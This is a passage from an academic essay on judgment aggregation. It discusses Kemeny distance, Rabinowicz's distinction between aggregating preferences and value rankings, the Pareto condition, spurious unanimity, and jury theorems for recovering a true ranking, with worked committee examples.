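The committee could accept only what all the closest rankings share and withhold judgment on the rest. In *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026), one alternative possibly precedes another if at least one of the closest rankings places it higher, and necessarily precedes it if all of them do. In Condorcet's profile, each project possibly precedes each of the others, but none does so necessarily, so the committee could not rank any project above another. If all three members had added a fourth project at the bottom, the committee could still have reported that this project was the worst.

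A group that accepts only the shared part may end up further from its members' opinions than if it had adopted one of their rankings. In Condorcet's profile, the shared part is the empty set of pairs, which has an average Kemeny distance of 3 from the submitted rankings, compared with 8/3 for each submitted ranking. This calculation treats silence as half a disagreement. If Anna accepts a proposition, the Hamming distance increases by 2 when the group accepts its negation and by 1 when the group accepts neither. Someone who thinks that a silent group doesn't disagree with anybody would reject the calculation.

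Rabinowicz finds a third possibility more reasonable, in which the group is undecided and the whole set of closest rankings represents its view. This set contains information that is lost if we keep only the comparisons that all its rankings share. The rankings a, b, c and c, b, a share no comparisons, and neither do Condorcet's three rankings. But a committee undecided between the first two has ruled out the library as the best project, while a committee undecided between Condorcet's three has not. *Numerical Judgment Aggregation* (Smits 2025) makes a similar distinction for judgments about quantities, where a person can report several numbers to express doubt or none to withhold judgment.

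Unlike silence, the undecided view does not increase the distance to the members' rankings. If the distance from a set of rankings to a person's ranking is the average distance from the rankings in the set, then a set of equally close rankings is as close to the members as each ranking in it. In Condorcet's profile, that distance is 8/3. This follows directly from defining the distance as an average, so it removes an objection to the undecided view but gives no reason to prefer it to picking one ranking.

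That choice depends on what the group needs the result for. Duddy and Piggins compare a tied outcome to a court that cannot reach a verdict, a situation for which legal systems have rules. A town council can likewise accept that its committee is undecided and choose the cheapest project, or draw lots, without claiming that the chosen project is the best. The council should not conclude from this that the three projects are equally good, because the committee might still be undecided if one of them were slightly improved.

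## Ties, indifference and the Pareto condition

Individual members can also submit ties, and how a group should treat them depends on what the rankings express. Suppose 100 people compare the wall with the library. Ten rank the wall higher, and ninety rank the two equally. If these are preference rankings, choosing the wall pleases ten people and frustrates nobody. If they are value rankings, ninety people have judged the projects equally good, and a group that ranks the wall higher sides with ten members against ninety.

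Rabinowicz uses cases like this to distinguish aggregating preferences from aggregating value rankings. Under the Pareto condition, a group must rank a above b if at least one member does and no member ranks b above a. He finds this condition plausible for preferences but expects any reasonable procedure for aggregating value rankings to violate it.

His argument about preferences assumes that a collective preference guides choices and that the group should try to satisfy its members. If the town declared a tie, it might toss a coin and build the library, and ten people would lose something and nobody would gain. One can also argue that if people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied, moving from b to a increases total welfare.

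On the piecemeal reading of value rankings, all 100 people accept that the wall is at least as good as the library, while ninety accept and ten deny that the library is at least as good as the wall. Majority support for both judgments favours a tie, but the Pareto condition would rank the wall higher because ten people do, and would do so even if only one person did. The holistic reading also favours the tie, since ninety people submitted that ranking and only ten ranked the wall higher.

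This assumes that the ninety judge the projects equally good. If they tied the projects only because they couldn't tell which was better, they haven't contradicted the ten, and the group could reasonably follow the ten. To tell these cases apart, a council has to let people leave a comparison open instead of recording a tie.

### Why minimising distance produces the tie

Rabinowicz's Observation 1 concerns groups that rank only two alternatives, a and b. If a minority ranks a above b and everyone else ranks them equally, a tie is closer on average to the individual rankings than a ranking of a above b, on any distance measure.

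To prove this for the 100 people, let k be the distance between the tie and the ranking a above b. It is greater than zero because the rankings differ, and it is the same in both directions because distances are symmetric. The tie is at distance 0 from ninety people and k from ten, so its average distance is 0.1k. The ranking a above b is at distance k from ninety people and 0 from ten, so its average is 0.9k. On Kemeny's measure k is 1, which gives 0.1 for the tie and 0.9 for a above b. Another measure may give a different k, but the tie's average is still smaller.

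The ranking b above a can't win either. If its distance is m from the tie and n from a above b, its average distance is 0.9m + 0.1n. By the triangle inequality, m + n is at least k, so this average is greater than 0.1k.

Penalising large distances more heavily doesn't help. If the group averages the squared distances, the result is 0.1k² for the tie and 0.9k² for a above b, so it still chooses the tie. It could instead minimise the largest distance to any member, and then the number of members at that distance. Both rankings have a largest distance of k, but ten people are that far from the tie and ninety are that far from a above b, so the group would again choose the tie. The result depends on which side has the majority. If 51 people ranked a above b and 49 tied them, minimising the average distance would put a above b, as the Pareto condition requires.

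### Ignoring people who are indifferent

Rabinowicz adds a companion principle, Indifference, which requires the collective ranking to stay the same if we remove everyone who ranks all the alternatives equally, as long as somebody remains. This seems reasonable for preferences, because no outcome can frustrate people who don't care which alternative they get. But it seems wrong for value rankings, since someone who judges all the alternatives equally good has made a judgment that others may deny.

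According to his Observation 2, minimising average distance also violates this principle, again for every distance measure. With all 100 people, the ranking that puts a above b doesn't have the smallest average distance. Without the ninety, it does, because its average distance from the remaining ten people is 0 and any other ranking's is positive. Removing the indifferent people therefore changes the result.

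Indifference, the unanimity condition and independence together imply the Pareto condition. Suppose somebody ranks a above b and nobody ranks b above a. By independence, the group can ignore all other alternatives when it compares these two. Anyone who ties a and b is then indifferent between all the remaining alternatives, so by indifference the group can ignore that person too. Everyone left ranks a above b, so by unanimity the group must as well. Rabinowicz gives this derivation little weight because he rejects independence, but it shows how closely indifference and the Pareto condition are related.

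### What a third alternative changes

With three alternatives, the Kemeny rule can put a above b even when most people tie them. Rabinowicz gives an example with three people.

| Member | Ranking | a against c | c against b | a against b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b | a | c | a |
| 2 | c first, a and b tied | c | c | Tie |
| 3 | a and b tied, c last | a | b | Tie |
| Majority | none | a | c | Tie |

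The ranking a, c, b is at Kemeny distance 0 from member 1's ranking and 3 from each of the others, so its average distance is 2. Three rankings tie a and b, with c above, below or level with them, and each has an average distance of 7/3. The Kemeny rule therefore selects a, c, b, which satisfies the Pareto condition.

Majorities rank a above c and c above b, which together imply that a belongs above b. The committee could keep a and b tied only by abandoning at least one of those comparisons, so the result doesn't come from ignoring the two people who tied them. Even if the rankings are value rankings, then, the committee has a reason to call the wall better than the library, although two of its three members judge them equally good. The example isn't enough to defend the Pareto condition in general, because a procedure satisfies a condition only if it never violates it.

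### Where both readings agree

If all 100 people rank the wall above the library, the group should too, whether they are reporting wants or judgments. The unanimity condition therefore holds in both cases, which differ only in whether the stronger Pareto condition holds.

The Kemeny rule always meets the unanimity condition. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) extends this result to related rules that compare alternatives in larger sets as well as in pairs. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (2023) calls the unanimity condition "Pareto efficiency", but a rule can meet it and still violate the Pareto condition as Rabinowicz defines it.

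Some other distances fail even the weaker test. If one person submits the ranking a, b, c and another submits c, a, b, both rank a above b. On Cook and Seiford's measure the two rankings are 4 apart, and the three-way tie is 2 away from each, so the tie is among the closest results. A group that adopted it would deny a judgment or disregard a preference that both members share.

### Paying for what few people want

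Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, questioned the Pareto condition for preferences in a private exchange with Rabinowicz. A group that prefers a to b should be willing to give up something to get a, but Seidenfeld asked why it should be when only a few members prefer a to b and the overwhelming majority are indifferent. Rabinowicz replied, on behalf of a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences, that the group still has a reason to give up something, but only something correspondingly small.

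Suppose each of the ten would pay up to $50 to have the wall instead of the library. If a dollar matters equally to everyone, the town could justify spending up to $500 more on the wall, or $5 per resident if everyone shared the cost equally. But the ninety would then prefer the library, because they would keep the $5. The Pareto condition applies only when the wall and the library cost the same, and in that case the ten people's preference still seems a sufficient reason to choose the wall.

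Arrhenius raised a difficulty for the other half of the test. Suppose the council asks for one best project, and everyone agrees that the wall and the library are better than all the others. All 100 people think the wall is one of the best projects, but only 90 think the library is. The group should therefore name the wall, even though most of its members judge the two equally good. Rabinowicz accepts this but replies that the council has changed the task by asking for one best project instead of a full value ranking.

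The reply is fair, but it narrows the practical difference between the two readings. A town that can build only one of the projects would build the wall on either reading. The readings diverge again if something the group didn't consider also matters, such as the library being slightly cheaper. If the projects are otherwise equally good, the council should build the library. If the wall is better, the council has to decide whether it is better by enough to justify the extra cost.

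### Whether distance methods are wrong for preferences

Rabinowicz concludes that methods based on distance are appropriate for value judgments but not for preferences. His proof covers every distance measure, so a different one won't help. Adjusting the penalty for ties, as *Partial rankings* (2018) allows, doesn't change the result for the 100 people as long as the penalty is positive. If the penalty is 0, ranking a and b as tied and ranking a above b are both at distance 0 from everyone's ranking, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

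However, a council that collects preferences could apply the penalty in one direction only. It could add 2 when the result reverses someone's order of two alternatives, 1 when the result ties two alternatives that she doesn't tie, and 0 when she ties two alternatives that the result doesn't. Ranking the wall above the library then gives a total of 0, while tying them gives 10. People who are indifferent between all the alternatives add nothing to any total, so removing them can't change the result.

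This count always satisfies the Pareto condition. Suppose somebody prefers a to b and nobody prefers b to a, but the result doesn't put a above b. Anyone who prefers a third alternative to a must also prefer it to b, and anyone who prefers b to a third alternative must also prefer a to it. Moving either a up or b down would therefore reduce the total, so the result didn't have the smallest total.

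The one-sided count isn't symmetric, so it isn't a distance and doesn't refute Observation 1. It differs from the Kemeny rule only in how it treats individual ties. If nobody submits a tie, the two select the same rankings, and the Pareto condition requires no more than the unanimity condition, which the Kemeny rule meets. The test therefore gives no reason to reject the Kemeny rule for elections in which voters must rank every candidate without ties. Where ties are allowed, the test shows that a group combining preferences shouldn't aim at similarity as such, because being indifferent to a result doesn't mean being dissatisfied with it.

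The same count would be wrong for value rankings, because it would ignore ninety people's judgment that the projects are equally good. So Rabinowicz is right that one procedure can't serve both purposes when people submit ties, though the two procedures can be much more alike than he suggests.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Rabinowicz sets aside two objections that apply to both the unanimity condition and the Pareto condition. One is Sen's 1970 proof that following unanimous preferences can conflict with leaving some matters to individuals. The other is that people may agree only because their reasons conflict.

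Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group of citizens hopes the traditional way of life will disappear, and expects the bridge to bring in enough goods, people and techniques to make that happen. The others value this way of life, but think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so they expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Both groups want the bridge, and an international organisation would pay for it. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge.

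Suppose two people are comparing plans a and b. If a certain event happens, plan a ends the old way of life and plan b preserves it. If it doesn't, the effects are reversed. One person wants the old way of life to end and thinks the event is 80 per cent likely. The other wants to preserve it and thinks the event is 20 per cent likely. Each gives plan a an 80 per cent chance of the outcome they want, so both prefer it. But whatever the correct probability is, plan a can't be the better bet for both of them.

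The same thing can happen when people choose a voting rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both favour requiring a two-thirds majority, because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it.

One remedy, used in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), is to respect unanimity only when people don't also disagree about what they want. Without some restriction, unanimity can conflict with other requirements on the group. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes earlier proofs that, if people's beliefs differ, a group that follows their unanimous preferences and maximises expected utility must let one person dictate. It adds an impossibility theorem that applies even if the group can take account of individual beliefs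 more flexibly.

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that a bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists want only the second. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so both groups favor the bridge. Mongin says an observer who has to base a judgment on the groups' reasons can't endorse both sets.

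This objection seems less persuasive if the cynics and sentimentalists are reporting preferences. Both groups know what they will get and would rather have it than not, so Rabinowicz's reason for satisfying preferences still applies. The objection is stronger against value judgments. A committee that declared the bridge better would have no explanation that all its members could accept, though its judgment might still be correct.

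Unanimous judgments can also be wrong in a way that an outsider can detect. Mongin imagines an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's draw. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will answer "odd", since the other ball was probably black. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. Both people reasoned well from what they knew, but their unanimous judgment is false. If they had heard each other's answers first, they would have worked this out themselves.

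Agreement can also hide evidence that the people who agree are unreliable. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers experts who all assign the same expected value to an option, although some are certain of one state of the world and others are certain of a different one. A decision-maker may reasonably conclude that she can't trust these experts and choose a safe alternative. For judgments, then, the unanimity condition is most plausible when people have already shared their evidence and don't reach the same answer from contradictory beliefs.

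### Building a verdict from criteria

People can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. Nehring's *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005) describes three judges who must award damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused harm by his negligence. One judge denies only the duty, another only the negligence, and the third only the causation, so all three reject damages. But two of the three accept each condition, so a court that decides each condition separately by majority vote must award damages.

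Pigozzi's proposal to minimise Hamming distance avoids this result. Rabinowicz notes that, in a case with the same structure, the judgment set that accepts everything is at distance 4 from each judge's set, while each judge's own set is at an average distance of 8/3 from the judges' sets. The court would therefore adopt one of the judges' sets and refuse damages. But Nehring points out that procedures of this kind may overturn a unanimous verdict when verdicts are derived from criteria in other ways.

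The court could also keep its separate votes and require more than two thirds of the judges to accept each condition. That remedy doesn't work for many other verdicts. Suppose a committee agrees that the wall is better than the library if the wall does better on at least three of five criteria.

| Member | Safety | Cost | Upkeep | Lifespan | Appearance | Is the wall better overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
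| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority on each criterion | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Requiring all three members to agree on a criterion gives the same result. If one member's support is enough, the committee favours the wall on all five criteria here and agrees with its members. But suppose one member favours the wall only on safety and cost, another only on upkeep and lifespan, and the third only on safety and appearance. Each concludes that the wall is not better overall, yet the committee would favour it on every criterion.

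Nehring proves a general result for cases where meeting an additional criterion never turns a favourable verdict unfavourable. If there are at least five criteria, and none is necessary or sufficient by itself, every non-dictatorial procedure that decides the criteria separately can overturn a unanimous verdict.

He doesn't conclude that groups must always follow the shared verdict. Suppose two people consider an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One thinks the events are 90 and 10 per cent likely, and the other thinks they are 10 and 90 per cent likely. Both put the chance of success at 9 per cent, which is too low to justify investing. Averaging their estimates makes each event 50 per cent likely, so the chance of success becomes 25 per cent, which is high enough to justify investing.

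Nehring thinks they should respect their shared refusal if they are investing their own money. But if they are trustees investing for a child, their own preferences have no weight, and he thinks they may use the 25 per cent estimate. The events are independent, so the separate estimates contain all the relevant evidence. On this view, the unanimity condition is compelling for preferences but not always for judgments.

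Nehring admits that this has a paradoxical consequence, because either trustee acting alone should refuse to invest. It is hard to see why a second trustee who also expects the investment to fail should make it a good one. The result also depends on how they combine their estimates. The geometric mean of their estimates is 30 per cent for each event, which leaves the chance of success at 9 per cent.

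Even if Nehring is right about the trustees, his argument doesn't justify a council in overruling a unanimous comparison when it has only the committee's value rankings. The council would also need the members' judgments on the criteria, and a reason to trust those judgments more than the rankings based on them.

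## Which procedure is more likely to find the true ranking

A committee's value rankings can also serve as evidence. If one ranking of the three projects is correct, which some people deny, the council will want the procedure most likely to find it. The council doesn't have this aim when it collects preferences, because Bert and his neighbour aren't trying to find anything out. Jury theorems are the main tools for studying how likely a procedure is to find the correct ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, they form the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which defend voting as a way of reaching correct decisions.

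### Judging a single comparison

Suppose three members judge whether the wall is better than the library. Each has a probability of 0.6 of being right, whichever project is better, and one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. List and Goodin calculated in *Epistemic Democracy* (2001) that this rises to 0.926 with 51 members and 0.979 with 101.

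Condorcet's jury theorem generalises the example to any odd number of members. It assumes that all members have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above 1/2 but below 1, and that their judgments are independent given the truth. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if both answers are equally probable beforehand, no procedure is more reliable than majority voting. But if members are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. Three members who are each right with probability 0.4 produce a correct majority with probability 0.352.

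Independent judgments are hard to achieve. Suppose all the members rely on the same engineer's report, which is sound with probability 0.8 and misleading with probability 0.2. Each member judges correctly with probability 0.7 if the report is sound and 0.3 if it is misleading. One member is then right 62 per cent of the time and a majority of three 67 per cent. But even a very large committee would be right only about 80 per cent of the time, because its majority would almost always be wrong when the report was misleading. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) argues that the classical theorem does not apply as it stands because it assumes independence. On weaker premises, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but they don't become infallible.

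### Judging every pair

Condorcet developed his theorem to deal with value rankings. He assumed that members submit no ties and that each member orders any given pair correctly with the same probability p, above 1/2. He also assumed that errors are independent, both between members and between one member's comparisons. He asked which ranking is most likely to be true, given the rankings that members submitted.

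If the majority comparisons form a ranking, the answer is that ranking. Condorcet also proposed a method for resolving cycles, but it gives consistent results only for three alternatives, according to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, worked out what Condorcet's assumptions imply in general.

In the committee of seven whose majorities formed a circle, two members submitted a, b, c, two submitted c, a, b, and three submitted b, c, a, which makes 21 comparisons in all. If the true ranking is b, c, a, then 13 of these comparisons are right and 8 are wrong, so the probability that the members would make exactly these comparisons is p¹³(1 − p)⁸. If the true ranking is a, b, c, then 11 are right and 10 are wrong, and the probability is p¹¹(1 − p)¹⁰. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))² times the second,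 or 2.25 times when p is 0.6.

The same calculation works for all six strict rankings. The last column assumes that they were equally probable before anyone voted.

| Possible true ranking | Agreements | Disagreements | Probability if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | 13 | 8 | 38% |
| a, b, c | 11 | 10 | 17% |
| c, a, b | 11 | 10 | 17% |
| b, a, c | 10 | 11 | 11% |
| c, b, a | 10 | 11 | 11% |
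| a, c, b | 8 | 13 | 5% |

In general, a ranking's likelihood is proportional to p^agreements × (1 − p)^disagreements. Agreements and disagreements always add up to the same total, so for any p above 1/2 the most probable ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements. Each disagreement adds 2 to the total Kemeny distance, so the Kemeny rule, restricted to strict rankings, selects the most probable ranking, and the council can apply it without knowing p. The council should not be too confident in the result, though, because in this example b, c, a is probably false even though it is more than twice as likely as any other ranking.

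The model also adds to the case against independence in the social choice sense. If the council takes each member to be right 60 per cent of the time and knows only that four of the seven rank the wall above the library, it should put the probability that the wall is better at 0.6. Once it also counts the larger majorities for the library over the pool and the pool over the wall, it should put the probability that the library is better at 0.61. Independence would require the council to ignore that evidence just because it concerns the pool, and a council that wants the truth has no reason to do so.

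The most probable ranking may not put the alternative that is most probably best at the top. Suppose three members of a committee of five submit the ranking wall, library, pool and the other two submit library, pool, wall. If p is 0.55, the most probable ranking is wall, library, pool, but the library has a 44 per cent probability of being the best project, against 40 per cent for the wall. This is because both rankings with the library on top fit the evidence fairly well, whereas the other ranking with the wall on top (wall, pool, library) contradicts all five members about the library and the pool. If p is 0.7, the wall is the most probable best project, at 62 per cent.

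Young points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best alternative, as the example shows. When p is close to 1/2, each extra agreement raises a ranking's probability by roughly the same small amount. The probability that the library is best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put it first. These rankings order the wall and the pool in opposite ways, so the members' opinions about that pair cancel out. That leaves the number of times members ranked the library above another project, which is its Borda score apart from a constant. The library beats the wall on this count by 12 points to 11. So a council that wants one project may need a different procedure from a council that wants a ranking, even if both want only to find the truth.

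The model still works when members leave comparisons open. If Anna can't compare the library with the pool, the council can record neither an agreement nor a disagreement for that pair and count the rest of her answers as before. This assumes that her missing answer is not evidence about which project is better. *Collective Decisions with Incomplete Individual Opinions* (Terzopoulou, 2021) has a chapter on finding the truth from incomplete judgments, including the optimal rule and how to assign tasks.

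### Independent errors and cycles

Condorcet's assumption that a member's errors on different pairs are independent conflicts with his assumption that she submits a ranking, because independent errors will sometimes make her comparisons form a circle. Suppose the true ranking is a, b, c, and she judges each pair correctly with probability p. Her comparisons form a circle if she gets only the comparison of a with c wrong, which has probability p²(1 − p), or only that comparison right, which has probability p(1 − p)². The total probability of a circle is p(1 − p), or 24 per cent when p is 0.6.

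One response is to let members submit circular judgments, as *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* does. The council can count agreements and disagreements as before, since the calculation never required each member's comparisons to be transitive.

The other response is to assume that members discard circular answers and think again until they have a ranking. At p = 0.6 they keep 76 per cent of their first attempts, whichever strict ranking is true. Discarding the rest therefore changes all the likelihoods by the same factor, and the Kemeny rule still selects the most probable strict ranking. But the errors in the submitted rankings are no longer independent, and members are no longer equally accurate on every pair. They order two neighbours in the true ranking correctly 60 per cent of the time, as before, but the best and worst projects 66 per cent of the time.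 This is because answers that order the best and worst projects wrongly are more likely to be circular, and so to be discarded, than answers that order them correctly.

People may also be better at comparing the best project with the worst simply because the difference is larger. The paper on variable probabilities relaxes Condorcet's assumption that every comparison is equally difficult, which can change the result. Suppose that, before discarding circles, members are right about neighbours with probability 0.6 and about the best and worst projects with probability 0.8. For the committee of seven, the rankings b, a, c and c, b, a are then each about 2.1 times as likely as b, c, a. Both put at opposite ends a pair that the committee ordered by five votes to two, and members' opinions are most reliable for the pair at the ends. So the argument from truth supports the Kemeny rule only if members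 are about equally good at every comparison, and few committees will know whether they are.

Ties cause a further difficulty. Rabinowicz rejects as unmotivated Condorcet's assumption that members submit no ties. Suppose each member answers all six questions of the piecemeal reading, each correctly with probability 0.6, and discards the whole set if it doesn't form one of the 13 rankings. The chance that her answers form a ranking then depends on the true ranking. It is 25.4 per cent if all three projects are equally good and 22.7 per cent if no two are. After correcting for this, a strict ranking is more probable than the three-way tie when both are equally close to what members submitted. With seven members, it is about 2.2 times as likely. The Kemeny rule could therefore select the three-way tie even though a strict ranking slightly further from the members' submissions was more probable.

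A Kemeny ranking can also be impractical to compute, because the problem is NP-hard and no known exact method stays fast as the number of alternatives grows. This doesn't matter for three projects, but it would for a hundred. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that Tideman's rule, which is much simpler, comes within a factor of two of the Kemeny score when it selects a winner.

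### Judging the whole ranking

Rabinowicz suggests that it might be worth assessing competence holistically, by how often a member gets the entire ranking right. Someone who picked one of the 13 possible rankings of three alternatives at random would be right with probability 1/13, or about 7.7 per cent, and a competent member must do better than that. With four alternatives the threshold falls to 1/75, so a member can be competent in this sense even if she nearly always gets the ranking wrong.

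List and Goodin proved a jury theorem for choices among several options, one of which is correct. If voters choose independently and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is more likely than any other to win a plurality, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. It approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, each option's share of the vote tends towards the probability that a voter chooses it. For example, if voters choose the correct option with probability 0.4 and two others with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins outright with probability 0.41 among 11 voters, 0.61 among 51 and 0.97 among 1,001.

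Beating chance is not enough if voters' errors concentrate on one wrong option. Suppose members choose the true ranking of the projects 10 per cent of the time, which is above 1/13, but choose a certain false one 15 per cent of the time because most of them overlook the running costs of the pool. A large committee will almost certainly choose a false ranking. Rabinowicz's threshold therefore needs an extra condition. He mentions two, either of which would be enough: all false rankings are equally likely to be chosen, or members are more likely to choose a ranking the closer it is to the truth.

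These conditions support different procedures. Recall the other committee of seven, in which three members submitted c, b, a, two submitted a, b, c, and two submitted a, c, b. Suppose each member chooses the true ranking with probability 0.25 and each of the other 12 with probability 0.0625. Each submission then makes the submitted ranking four times as likely relative to the others. The ranking c, b, a has one more submission than either of its rivals, so it is four times as likely as either to be the true one. But on Condorcet's model with p = 0.6, the ranking a, c, b is 2.25 times as likely as c, b, a, because it has 13 agreements and c, b, a has 11. The council would need to know what kind of mistakes its members make before choosing between plurality over rankings and the Kemeny rule.

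Treating all errors as equally likely seems wrong for most committees. Someone who misjudges the pool's running costs may put it one place too high, but she is unlikely to reverse the whole ranking. So a submitted ranking is also evidence for similar rankings, and plurality does not use this evidence. Assuming equally likely errors might suit a committee whose members each apply one of several theories of what makes a project good, since a member with the wrong theory could submit any ranking.

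Plurality also can't select a ranking that nobody submitted, even when that ranking is the most probable. In the earlier example, the three committee members submitted b, a, c, d; a, c, b, d; and a, b, d, c. The ranking a, b, c, d, which none of them submitted, agrees with 15 of their 18 comparisons, while each submitted ranking agrees with 14. On Condorcet's model with p = 0.6, a, b, c, d is therefore 1.5 times as likely as any of the submitted rankings.

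List and Goodin think the choice of procedure matters little for finding the truth. They compared plurality with pairwise majority voting, Borda's count and two procedures that eliminate options one at a time. Suppose each of 51 voters has a 0.4 probability of ranking the correct option first and a 0.3 probability of ranking each of two other options first. Plurality then finds the correct option with probability 0.67. The Coombs system, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the most last-place rankings, does best of the five, with probability 0.78. They consider such differences small enough for groups to choose a procedure on other grounds, such as fairness or simplicity.

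That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to Anna's committee. List and Goodin were looking for one correct option out of at most three, not a correct ranking of them all. They also had to assume how a voter's second choice depends on the same probabilities as her first, and they admit that other assumptions are possible. A difference of 11 percentage points seems worth having if the members have already submitted full rankings, because using those rankings takes no extra work.

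### How far the result is from the truth

A false ranking may be close to the true one, so Rabinowicz also considers a ranking's expected distance from truth, which is its average distance from the possible true rankings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the council thinks that the true ranking is c, b, a with probability 0.4, a, b, c with probability 0.3, and a, c, b with probability 0.3. The first is the most likely to be true, but its expected Kemeny distance is 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 3. The expected distance of a, c, b is 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.2.

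Because Kemeny's distance counts a mistaken tie half as much as a reversed order, this aim leads to a simple rule for each pair. Putting a above b is the best option if a is better with a probability above 1/2, and a tie is best if neither project reaches 1/2. In the example, the wall is better than the library with probability 0.6 and better than the pool with probability 0.6, and the pool is better than the library with probability 0.7. These comparisons give a, c, b. (If they formed a cycle, the council would have to compare whole rankings.)

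The table compares the two aims for a committee of three. In this example, the true ranking is strict, each member has p = 0.6 and discards circular answers, and the committee settles any tie between rankings by lot.

| Source of the ranking | Probability that it is true | Expected Kemeny distance from truth |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 28.4% | 2.27 |
| Three members, plurality over rankings | 31.1% | 2.15 |
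| Three members, Kemeny rule | 34.8% | 1.94 |

The Kemeny rule does better by both standards, as expected if members tend to make small mistakes. At least on Condorcet's assumptions, each majority comparison becomes almost certain to be correct as the committee grows, so the rule's probability of finding the true ranking approaches 1 and its expected distance from it approaches 0. Rabinowicz wanted a good procedure to have these properties, but described his suggestions as "unproven and shaky conjectures".

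He also needed a standard of competence that uses distance. His proposal starts with a person who knows nothing and regards all 13 rankings as equally probable. Her best choice is to call all three projects equally good. That ranking is 3 away from each of the six strict rankings, 2 away from each of the six with one tied pair, and 0 away from itself, so its expected distance is (18 + 12)/13 = 30/13, or about 2.31. The other rankings with ties have an expected distance of 36/13, and the strict rankings have 39/13, which is 3. A competent member should have a lower expected distance than 30/13. (Rabinowicz writes "higher" here, and again when he compares the group's result with a single member's, but his argument requires "lower" in both places.)

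This standard depends heavily on how likely ties are. If the 13 rankings are equally probable, any two given projects have a 3/13, or 23 per cent, chance of being equally good, which seems high for a library and a swimming pool. If the council is sure that no two projects are equally good but knows nothing else, every ranking has an expected distance of 3, because its distances from any strict ranking and from the reverse of that ranking add up to 6. The all-equal ranking then has no advantage. The single member in the table is clearly competent by this second standard but only just competent by Rabinowicz's.

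The result about ignorance comes from Rabinowicz's work on fairness, beginning with *Presumption of Equality* (Rabinowicz 2008), where he asks why we should treat people equally when we don't know of any relevant difference between them. In *Presumption of Equality as a Requirement of Fairness* (Rabinowicz 2011), he represents the possible ways of treating people as points in space, and unfairness as the distance from the treatment they deserve. Equal treatment normally lies at the centre. If we don't know where the fair treatment lies, and no direction is more likely than another, treating people equally minimises the expected unfairness. It can also limit the unfairness in the worst case. Likewise, when ranking three projects, the all-equal ranking is at most 3 from the true ranking, while a strict ranking can be 6 away.

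He gives a counterexample in which equal treatment isn't central. Two candidates both deserve scholarships, but one of the two available scholarships is more attractive. The only way to treat the candidates equally is to give neither a scholarship, which would be grossly unfair to both.

Equality is more attractive as a way of treating people than as a judgment about value. We can treat two people equally without claiming that they deserve the same, and Rabinowicz says this may be justified even if we know that they don't deserve the same. But a committee that ranks three projects equally asserts that they are equally good. If it knows nothing about the projects, that ranking is no more likely to be true than any other, and the committee would do better to say that it doesn't know.

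That honesty doesn't lower the expected distance. Suppose the committee is undecided between all 13 rankings. If we measure the distance from this undecided view to the truth as an average over the 13 rankings, as Rabinowicz proposes for sets of rankings, the expected distance is 480/169, or about 2.84. Asserting that all the projects are equally good does better, at 2.31, even though the committee has no evidence for it. This seems to be a flaw in using distance as the only standard. In Klarman's *Judgment Aggregation as Maximization of Epistemic and Social Utility*, the value of a collective judgment depends on its truth, how much information it contains and how far the members agree with it. A group can then weigh the risk of being wrong against the drawback of saying too little.

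### Reliability when some judgments follow from others

Rabinowicz hoped to answer some of his questions about truth with Stephan Hartmann. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger studied how reliable distance-based procedures are in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (2009), though for groups that judge a conclusion and the reasons for it, not a ranking. In their example, a city council may build a harbour with public money if and only if there is enough demand for it and it won't badly affect a nearby marine reserve. Each member judges each premise correctly with probability p and draws the conclusion that follows.

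They compared procedures that give different weights to members' judgments on the conclusion. If the weight is zero, the council votes on the premises and infers the conclusion. If it is 1, the procedure is Pigozzi's, which minimises Hamming distance. As the weight grows without limit, the procedure becomes a direct vote on the conclusion.

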